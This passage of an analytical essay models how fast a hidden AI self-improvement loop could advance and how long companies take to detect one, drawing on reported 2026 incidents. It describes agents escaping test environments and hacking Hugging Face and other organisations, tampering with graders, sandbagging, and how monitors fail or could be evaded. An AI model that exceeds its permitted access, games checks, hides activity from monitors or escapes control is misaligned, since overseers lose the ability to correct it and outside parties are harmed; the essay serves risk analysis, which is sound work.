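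If only the compute for experiments falls to a tenth, Davidson and Houlden's main equation gives 50% of the original speed, close to the researchers' answer of 60%. Cutting the AI workforce to a tenth as well halves the speed again, to 25%. Starting from the researchers' 60% instead gives 30%, which would reduce an eightfold speed-up to 2.4-fold. There is no researchers' estimate to check the equation against for a hundredfold cut, and a researcher who can manage with a tenth of the usual compute may not manage with a hundredth.

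A real loop would probably not have the same share of every resource. Running agents takes little compute and large experiments are easy to notice, so the loop might have plenty of AI researchers but little capacity to test their ideas. With 10% of the AI labour and 1% of the experiments, an eightfold speed-up would fall to about the ordinary pace.

The developer has the same AI and the rest of the chips. If it used the other 90% for its own research, that research would run at 7.5 times the ordinary pace, while the loop ran at twice the ordinary pace. In four weeks the developer's software would become about five times as efficient and the loop's about 1.5 times. The hidden system would fall behind the visible frontier if it relied only on its own discoveries. If it also had access to the developer's discoveries, it could get ahead, but only by what its own work had added. A developer that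 slowed its own research, for example to check each result for safety, would be easier to overtake.

### Methods that work only at large scale

The calculation treats research on a few chips as a slower version of research on many. This may be too generous to a hidden loop, because some methods help much more in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and measuring how much compute different improvements saved. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the design that came before the transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76 times, far below the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

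Gains that grow with scale can explain most of the gap. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The paper's figures imply that the transformer's advantage grows about fivefold with every hundredfold increase in compute. If a new method followed the same pattern, a loop working at a hundredth of the developer's scale would get only about a fifth of the benefit.

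Small tests can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The rule gave too little weight to data, partly because they had worked with small models. At that scale it performs about as well as the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, so researchers could hardly have distinguished the two with a small test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 training runs.

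Separate gains may also overlap. Multiplying the savings from the individual improvements would have predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. A hidden AI that tested its ideas one at a time to save compute could badly overestimate how much it had improved.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs and describe an extreme version:

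capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. If a developer has 100 units of each, its capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. A hidden loop with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute has a capability of 10 × 10, or 100. Better algorithms would not raise that figure until the loop had more compute.

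That version is probably too pessimistic for a hidden loop, which could look for methods that suit small training runs. Its compute may also be large in absolute terms. One percent of the compute that Forethought assumes for training the first fully automated researcher is more than 7,000 times the 2023 training budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculations. A loop with that much compute could discover and use a method like the transformer, and would mainly miss methods that need even larger runs.

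The measurements come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to training runs thousands of times larger. Their study covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and the software tools that agents use. A hidden loop with little compute would probably rely heavily on these, and nobody knows whether their benefits grow as much with scale.

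### Hiding and growing at the same time

A hidden loop that uses a larger share of compute does its research faster but is easier to notice. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, by Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, describes this conflict for an AI that has escaped from its owners and has to hide, improve itself and gather resources such as money, allies and computing power. Large training runs would expose the AI, so it can't improve quickly while it hides. Without improvement, it has no advantage over other AIs. Gathering resources takes time away from improvement and attracts attention.

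The escaped AI could alternate between these tasks, but Turchin argues that this would take longer than working openly with plenty of compute, and rival AI projects would keep advancing in the meantime. The AI would also lose access to its former developer's new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may be able to keep its advances in algorithms, data and hardware from spreading to the rest of the industry. An AI that stays inside the company may be able to use those advances, and it already has chips within reach.

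One reader replied to Turchin that large training runs are easy to keep secret, pointing out that outsiders know no details of the runs at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines or many smaller AI companies. Turchin called this a good point but answered that the data centres presumably know who their customers are. Managers at those companies also knew about the runs and could have stopped them, whereas a hidden loop has to conceal its work from the people who control the chips.

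How much the conflict limits a loop depends on how detection time changes with the loop's size. With λ at 0.6, doubling the compute share makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If doubling the share also cuts detection time to less than two thirds, the loop gains less overall. Ignoring feedback, a loop with 10% of the compute gains as much in 4 weeks as one with 1% gains in 16 weeks, or one with all of it gains in a week. A small loop that the developer overlooks for months could therefore gain as much as a large one caught within days.

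The best evidence on what agents could hide is METR's assessment of four AI companies in early 2026, which found that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This suggests a hidden loop could use only a very small share of compute, at least once a company starts looking. Chan and colleagues estimate that 1% of OpenAI's tokens would be enough for about 200,000 AI researchers, which would surely count as significant. A loop with less than 1% would run at less than twice the ordinary pace, even with a 32-fold speed-up. But it might be able to use more before anyone suspected it.

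METR's finding is also getting old. The assessment from the spring appears to be the latest on rogue deployments across the four companies. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise from August to October, but the reports METR published in early November cover only automated research at Anthropic.

Since then, agents have taken over more of the companies' research. The more compute they use for their assigned work, the less a given amount of hidden work stands out.

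### When the company's leaders know

If a company's leaders know that its AI is improving itself and hide this from everyone else, the AI would no longer be slowed by having little compute and could do research at full speed. This isn't a hidden loop as defined here, because the developer knows about it, but late detection would have a similar effect on governments and the public. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, twelve weeks of secrecy would then allow about a year of overall AI progress.

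*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might do this because its leaders fear that another country would steal the AI, that rivals would speed up, or that their own government would shut the project down or take it over. Secrecy would also become easier as AI replaced staff. A small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, so few people would need to know. The essay's guess is that the project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the company could raise part of this by selling weaker models.

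Those sales would use some of the company's chips, but this would slow the project only modestly. A project with half the compute would keep about two thirds of its speed under the earlier equation, so an eightfold speed-up would still be more than fivefold.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company's data centres were serving customers or running internal agents, because the two look very similar and most of the construction would be over before the rapid progress began. Someone might calculate that a company had far more compute than its public models needed, but they would need to know how much compute each model used and how many people used it. Companies could make this harder to estimate by serving small, efficient models to the public.

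The essay also gives several reasons to doubt that the secret would last. Foreign intelligence agencies might discover the project, employees might talk, and the demand for electricity would be hard to conceal. The company might also need customers to help improve its models and publicity to attract investors. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. Its assumption that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones already looks dated. Peter Wildeford points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI companies now have more powerful models than those they have released.

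An independent group with access to the company could make such a project much harder to hide. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and METR can publish its findings without prior approval.

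The arrangement is voluntary and covers only one company. Anthropic can still redact some information, including customer data and certain details of how its models work. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

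## How long does detection take?

Nobody has documented a hidden self-improvement loop, so nobody knows how long one would run before people noticed it. The nearest cases come from 2026, when AI agents at several companies broke into other organisations' systems without anyone intending them to. The developers took about two to four months to find out.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, unauthorised activity had begun two months earlier, during training:

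| Date | What happened | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents in an internal software service | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using these messages, and some forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the service had crashed | 54 |
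| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | 57 to 62 |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably behind the attack | 69 |

The first message was a stored file, so the agents left a trace at once. People noticed the activity after about 14 days and took another 55 to recognise what it meant, which made recognition the longest stage. Dating the noticing from the automated alert instead gives 46 days for noticing and 23 for recognition, but an internal team had seen the activity a month before that alert. Staff decided to stop the evaluation and began shutting it down about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face.

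OpenAI was slow to recognize what was happening even though its staff had much of the information. Those who investigated the June alert worked out that agents in the evaluation were exchanging messages through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the leaders responsible for the response to the crash didn't know about the messages or their significance. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

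Detection latency arguably ended on 27 June, when staff knew roughly what the agents were doing, and the last 23 days were a delay in deciding. A hidden self-improving AI would gain just as much during those days whether they are counted as detection time or decision time.

OpenAI also had help from outside. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, five days after it began. When OpenAI's staff found stolen login details on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that the details matched its own findings. A loop that stayed inside one company would have no outside victim to report it.

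If a hidden loop ran for the same 69 days at the ordinary pace, with software efficiency doubling every three months, its software would become about 1.7 times as efficient. At eight times that pace, it would become about 67 times as efficient. With a tenth of the compute, that figure would fall to 2.9.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten these delays, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about ten days before the incident was actually recognised. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour.

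Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this worked, the stages after an alert would take about an hour instead of 23 days, but the time before the alert would be no shorter. The monitors look for signs such as deception, data theft and sabotage. An agent that improved a training method during what looked like an assigned experiment might show none of these signs unless its written reasoning revealed what it was doing.

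### Breaches that companies found by looking back

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Australia announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

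Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for longer. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The security firm Irregular had helped to set up the tests, and a mistake had left the models with a route to the internet. Anthropic started looking for breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had found all three breaches by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic found it within about three days of OpenAI's disclosure.

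Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests with Irregular. Press reports don't say when Google found out. Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If that is right, Google knew by then, and may have known much earlier. It publicly confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google had not thought it needed to disclose them publicly, because Gemini had stopped by itself and done no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

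The time until a developer discovers a breach and the time until the public hears of it can differ a lot:

| Case | Start | Developer found out | Time to discovery | Public disclosure | Further time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days | 21 July | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 days | 24 September | At least 43 days |
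| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 30 July | 6 days |
| Gemini | May | Late July at the latest | At most 13 weeks | 18 September | At least 7 weeks |

Late disclosure can prolong a similar problem elsewhere, even if the developer has already stopped its own hidden loop. OpenAI (2026) published its first account one day after making the connection, and Anthropic found its own breaches three days later. If OpenAI had waited six weeks, as it did after documenting the Medicare breach, Anthropic might not have started looking until September.

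The four cases are not independent measurements of latency, because Anthropic's discovery followed directly from OpenAI's and the late July warning about Gemini came days after both. Without the Hugging Face attack, some of these delays would probably have been longer.

### How well these cases predict a hidden loop

The record leaves out every case that nobody has found. It also favours short delays, because a breach from May 2026 that takes a year to discover will not appear in it until May 2027. More cases have already emerged. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, and the company later reported a fourth. OpenAI revealed in September that its agents had also hacked a software packaging service in May. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models first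 breached noticed anything at the time.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of the Hugging Face case, which involved about 1,200 agents. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. None of them was trying to improve itself.

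OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, though they sometimes tampered with their own outputs to fool the automated grader. They described the deception openly in their written reasoning, and they sent so much traffic through the internal service that it crashed. People needed 69 days to understand these conspicuous agents, and they could need longer for a system that deliberately hid its activity.

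In some ways, a hidden loop might be easier to find than the breaches at Medicare, Anthropic and Google. Those breaches were short, so the developers had to find a few unusual events in old records. A self-improving AI has to keep running experiments and storing results, which gives people new chances to notice it every day. Companies have also tightened their monitoring since July. METR judged that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, and Anthropic's quick review also suggests that detection time depends a lot on when somebody starts looking.

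Routine monitoring is harder because unauthorised activity is rare. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a breach. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one innocent run in a thousand would raise about 141 false alarms. Staff who had just dismissed dozens of false alarms could easily dismiss a real one, as OpenAI's staff came close to doing in June.

### Warnings based on the pace of progress

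A company could instead watch for the results of self-improvement, since AI that improves itself should eventually advance unusually fast. OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes a sign of this kind. Under the April 2025 version, AI reaches the highest level of self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An AI agent that outperforms human research scientists also reaches this level.

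The pace-based sign comes late because a company can confirm it only after the fast progress has happened. If "several months" means three, AI will by then have advanced as much as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. A shorter period would give earlier warnings but more false ones, since a single strong model can look like a lasting change of pace. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic drew on about a year of faster progress and was still imprecise.

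A hidden loop might never trigger this warning. The company measures the pace of the models it knows about, and if the loop's improved models stayed hidden, that pace would stay the same or perhaps slow slightly because the loop was using compute. The warning would work only if the hidden improvements reached the company's official models, for example because agents used their better methods in assigned work.

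Records of the compute and purpose of each experiment could give an earlier warning. If a company knew how much compute each AI-directed experiment used and which project it served, an experiment that served no project would stand out within days. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no systematic reporting of this information, from the leading AI companies to hardware vendors. There is also no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas.

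Companies may keep better records privately, and Anthropic publishes an index of how much research its AI does. But outsiders can't compare companies or check whether all the compute is accounted for. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents already have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems.

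### When detection comes at random

How soon people detect a loop depends partly on luck, such as which log an analyst happens to read. Suppose a loop is equally likely to be caught in any week, however long it has already run. The detection rate, h, is then constant, and the average latency is 1/h. Suppose also that the loop's software grows at a constant rate, g:

chance of staying hidden for t weeks = e^(−h × t)

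gain after t weeks = e^(g × t)

Here e is about 2.718, and g is 0.693 × f / D, which gives the same growth as the earlier formula with doublings. Averaging the gain over all possible detection times gives:

expected gain = h / (h − g), if g is below h

If g is at least h, the average gain is infinite. The chance of staying hidden shrinks each week, but the gain grows at least as fast, so rare long delays dominate the average.

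With an average latency of four weeks, h is 0.25 a week. The table below assumes that software ordinarily doubles every 13 weeks. It leaves out feedback and limits on compute.

| Speed of research | Gain after exactly four weeks | Median gain with random detection | Expected gain with random detection | Chance of ten or more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 1.24 times | 1.16 times | 1.3 times | Negligible |
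| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | Negligible |
| 4 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 6.8 times | 0.03% |
| 8 times | 5.5 times | 3.3 times | No finite value | 1.7% |

At the ordinary pace, chance differences in detection time hardly affect how much a loop gains. At eightfold speed, half of all loops would improve less than 3.3-fold, because most detections come sooner than the average. But about one loop in 58 would stay hidden for more than 16 weeks and double at least ten times, improving more than a thousandfold. A company that had caught several loops early could easily conclude that its detection was good enough.

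The expected gain becomes infinite once research runs at about 4.7 times the ordinary pace. If the average latency were ten weeks, close to the delay in the Hugging Face case, that limit would fall to about 1.9 times, below the factor of 2.8 that METR's assessment implied for Anthropic as a whole.

How alarming this is depends on how the loss is measured. If it is measured in months of AI progress, the average loss is the same as with a fixed four-week delay, because doubling the delay only doubles the loss. The rare long delays dominate the average only if the harm grows with the capability gained, or rises sharply once the system passes some level of capability.

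### If the system gets better at hiding

The detection rate h may not stay constant. A more capable system might learn which records people check and make its experiments look more ordinary. The rate would then fall as the loop continued, and some loops might never be caught.

Suppose the detection rate h starts at 0.25 a week and halves with every doubling of the loop's software. At the ordinary pace, people would catch more than 99% of loops. At eightfold speed, 56% would never be detected, because h would fall so quickly that later weeks would add little chance of discovery. If h halved only once every four doublings, about 10% would escape at that speed.

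These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured how hiding improves with capability. The detection rate could also rise, because a growing loop might use more compute or run more agents, and the developer could use its own improving AI to search for it. Even if each loop's detection rate stayed constant, the loops still running after several months would tend to be the ones hardest to find from the start. A company could mistake this for AI getting better at hiding.

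Regular searches would limit the longest delays. Suppose a company checks all its computing jobs often enough to end any hidden loop within 26 weeks. With the constant detection rate and eightfold speed, the expected gain would be about 240-fold. Only one loop in 665 would last the full 26 weeks, but those loops would account for about 40% of that average. If searches ended every loop within 12 weeks, the expected gain would fall to about 19-fold.

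This works only if the search finds every incident. Anthropic's fourth incident shows that a company can search more than 100,000 records and still miss one.

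## How large a lead would matter?

A hidden self-improving AI's lead is usually smaller than its gain, because its developer's research continues in the meantime. The danger depends on the size of that lead and on how large a lead the AI needs before people can no longer stop it.

### Gaining capability but losing ground

In the earlier example, a hidden loop runs at twice the ordinary pace on a tenth of the compute, while the company's own research runs at about eight times the ordinary pace. In four weeks, the company makes about 16 weeks' worth of ordinary overall AI progress, and the loop makes four. A hidden system that started level with the visible frontier and relied on its own discoveries is then 12 weeks behind it.

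The loop can keep up only by using the company's discoveries. An agent that works on the company's research can probably read much of its code and many of its results, and it may be able to switch to each new model as soon as the company trains it. To stay level in this example, the loop has to use three quarters of the company's progress. If it uses all of it, the hidden system leads by the loop's own unshared discoveries, which are worth at most four weeks of ordinary progress. If the company independently makes half of the same discoveries, the lead is two weeks. After each switch to a new model, the loop also has to redo any fine-tuning it did on the old one.

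The company would need only one week to make up a lead of four weeks at AI's earlier pace, since it now moves four times as fast. Faster AI would hardly change this, because it would speed up both the hidden AI and the company. By the earlier estimate of the compute penalty, four weeks of research on a tenth of the chips is worth about one week on the other nine tenths, and four weeks on a hundredth of the chips is worth less than two days. The lead would last longer if the company used most of its chips to serve customers or had paused its own research.

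### What a lead is worth on benchmarks

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A hidden loop at eightfold speed would gain about that much in four weeks, but its lead would be that large only if it also took in everything the company discovered.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score used earlier, the average gap was 8 points. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models 37 weeks apart. At that pace, 16 weeks of progress would add only about 3.6 points.

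The two figures differ because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. A new closed model can widen the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months is still measured from the date when a closed model first matched the open model's score.

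For a hidden loop, 3.6 points is the better guide. It is close to the 4.4 points calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures for the same four weeks. At twofold speed, the loop would lead by about 0.9 points, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Benchmarks can barely measure leads this small. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overlap, even though the models are 8 points apart on its index. The scores also change as Epoch updates the index. Epoch earlier estimated that open models lagged by three months, or about 7 points, and compared this to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

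A general score can also hide a larger lead in one skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A hidden self-improving AI that focused on hacking or evading monitors might likewise be further ahead in those skills than its overall score suggested.

### Copies, speed and ability

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviation here measures how much ability varies among people within a profession. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

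In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use his estimate to describe a million-fold gain. A company that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each of these AIs would surpass the top human expert in ability by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

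The gains from a short detection delay are far smaller in most cases. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Greenblatt's estimate gives:

| Hidden loop | Equivalent overall progress | Gain in effective compute | Number of copies | Speed of each copy | Gain in ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold speed for 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.02 times | 0.1 |
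| Eightfold speed for 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.07 times | 0.4 |
| Median case for 12 weeks | 53 weeks | 10 times | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.2 |
| Fast case at its ceiling | 6 years | 1 million times | About 700 times | 4 times | 7 |

In a field of two million people, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations would move someone from about 63rd place to about 12th. That is a real advantage in research, but it would not put the AI beyond human understanding. The gain in the fast case would put it beyond human understanding, and could take less than four weeks with all of a company's compute.

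Greenblatt stresses that the figure of 1.2 standard deviations of ability per tenfold increase in effective compute is uncertain. It comes partly from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests 2 to 6 instead. At 6, four weeks at eightfold speed would add nearly two standard deviations. He also warns that extra ability may bring little benefit in some fields once AI is beyond the human range.

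The loop would also need better software to make up for having fewer chips. With a tenth of the compute, it would need software nine times as good as the company's to do as much work in total. At twofold speed, reaching that level would take about 21 weeks, even if the loop used all of the company's discoveries and the company independently made none of the loop's discoveries.

### Whether a few months can be decisive

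One view is that advantage grows smoothly with capability, so a few months' lead decides nothing. There is some evidence for this: companies with closed models have stayed several months ahead of everyone who relies on open ones, and none of them has gained control over the rest of the world. But people supervise those companies' models, and several companies have models near the frontier, so this doesn't show what an AI could do with the same lead if it were trying to avoid supervision.

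In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from history that a short lead could be enough to take over the world. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He infers that a power 30 years ahead of the others could have conquered everyone. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough.

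The median loop also gains four months in four weeks, but this figure is not comparable to Kokotajlo's. He measures the lead at the accelerated pace, whereas the loop's four months are months of progress at the ordinary pace, which would take the company about one month. The great powers also had armies and factories, while a hidden loop has only better software. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In his improved version of the argument, whether a lead lasts depends on how well the leader can keep its ideas from leaking.

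A similar dispute concerns countries that develop advanced AI first. RAND describes one view that rivals will invest and imitate until the leader's advantage erodes, and another that the leader could entrench its position permanently. A hidden loop differs because nobody can imitate discoveries they don't know about. But once the loop is found, the developer can read its code and results, and most of the lead may disappear within days, so the AI would have to entrench itself before then.

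Greenblatt's guess about when people would lose control also suggests that an AI would need a large gain to escape it. He thinks people might barely be able to control AIs four standard deviations above the best humans, with strict limits on the AIs' speed and number and extensive human auditing. An AI that started slightly below the best researchers would need three to four years of ordinary progress to reach that level. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, that much progress would take at least seven months with all of the company's compute.

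But his guess is about AIs that people know they are using and have tried to contain. A hidden AI might need only enough skill to get past one company's monitoring, or to keep running after somebody tries to shut it down. In early 2026, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. If that is right, four weeks at eightfold speed could make a similar difference, since it equals 32 weeks of ordinary progress.

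Both views could be right, because a smooth improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose a hidden loop has to pass one check every day for four weeks. If it passes each check 90% of the time, its chance of lasting the four weeks is 5%. At 99% per check, the chance is 75%, and at 99.9% it is 97%. Going from 90% to 99% is a small change on any single day, but over four weeks it turns near-certain detection into probable escape. In reality, a check might catch the same mistake every time or miss it every time, so the change could be more or less abrupt.

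### How a threshold changes detection latency

The longer a self-improving AI goes unnoticed, the more capability it can gain. If a capable enough AI can avoid detection, the latency also depends on the gain, because a self-improvement loop that reaches that level of capability keeps running. The important question is then whether people find the loop before it reaches that level.

Suppose detection comes at random, as in the previous section, with an average latency of four weeks, until the loop crosses the threshold. After that, they never find it. The chance of crossing in time is:

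chance of reaching the threshold = e^(−h × N × D / f)

Here h is the weekly detection rate of 0.25, N is the number of software doublings needed to reach the threshold, D is the ordinary doubling time of 13 weeks, and f is the speed of research. Without feedback, the results are:

| Doublings needed | Ordinary pace | 2 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | Less than 0.01% | 0.8% | 30% |
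| 10 | Negligible | Negligible | 1.7% |

If the threshold were one doubling away and research were sped up eightfold, two thirds of loops would escape. People would catch the rest within 12 days, and in about five days on average, so detection would look fast in the company's records.

Whether a hidden AI's gain or its lead matters depends on who or what monitors it. People who read logs hardly get better at it from month to month, so a hidden AI could cross the threshold simply by improving. If the company's newest model reads the logs, the monitor improves along with the visible frontier. A hidden AI that relied only on its own discoveries would then become easier to catch as it fell behind the frontier, even though it was more capable than when it started.

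### What would show that a threshold exists

A company could test for a threshold by having successive models attempt hidden work under the same monitoring, with a few people who know about the test ready to stop the models. If each new model escapes detection slightly more often, advantage is growing smoothly. A threshold would appear as a sharp fall in detection between two models that score only a few ECI points apart. Each attempt would have to last weeks, since a one-day trial could easily miss the difference between passing 90% and 99% of checks.

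The company would need to test separately whether it can shut down a loop it has found. Going unnoticed for a while may take little skill, as the Hugging Face case suggests, but surviving an active search is much harder.

These tests would give misleading results if a model deliberately did badly. Anthropic's pilot Sabotage Risk Report covers nine pathways by which an AI's sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's review of the report lists the first as broad "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, on safety research. If a model hid its ability to evade monitoring, the company would think the threshold was further away than it was.

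### What stopping the loop leaves behind

Shutting down a hidden loop ends its access to the company's chips and stops it from improving further. But the effects of several pathways in Anthropic's report could continue after the shutdown. An AI might copy itself to computers outside the company, hide weaknesses in code to help future models, or tamper with their training data.

An escaped copy would keep its existing capability but lose access to the company's chips and any later discoveries. In the twofold example, the company would overtake it after about a week. Most people outside the company would be further behind than the company. If open models trail the visible frontier by four months, the copy would start about five months ahead of open models, and probably further ahead in hacking. Defenders who could use the company's newest models would be at less of a disadvantage.

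Altered successors can be dangerous even without a capability lead. If the loop has tampered with the training of the company's next official model, that model is the visible frontier, and people will keep using it after the loop is shut down. Finding the change might require a second investigation, with its own detection latency.

The safest response would be to go back to models and data from before the loop began, but the longer the loop goes unnoticed, the more work this would undo. A company that had been improving its software at eightfold speed and found the loop after 69 days might have to discard or recheck about nine months' worth of ordinary AI progress, even if the hidden system had never been ahead.
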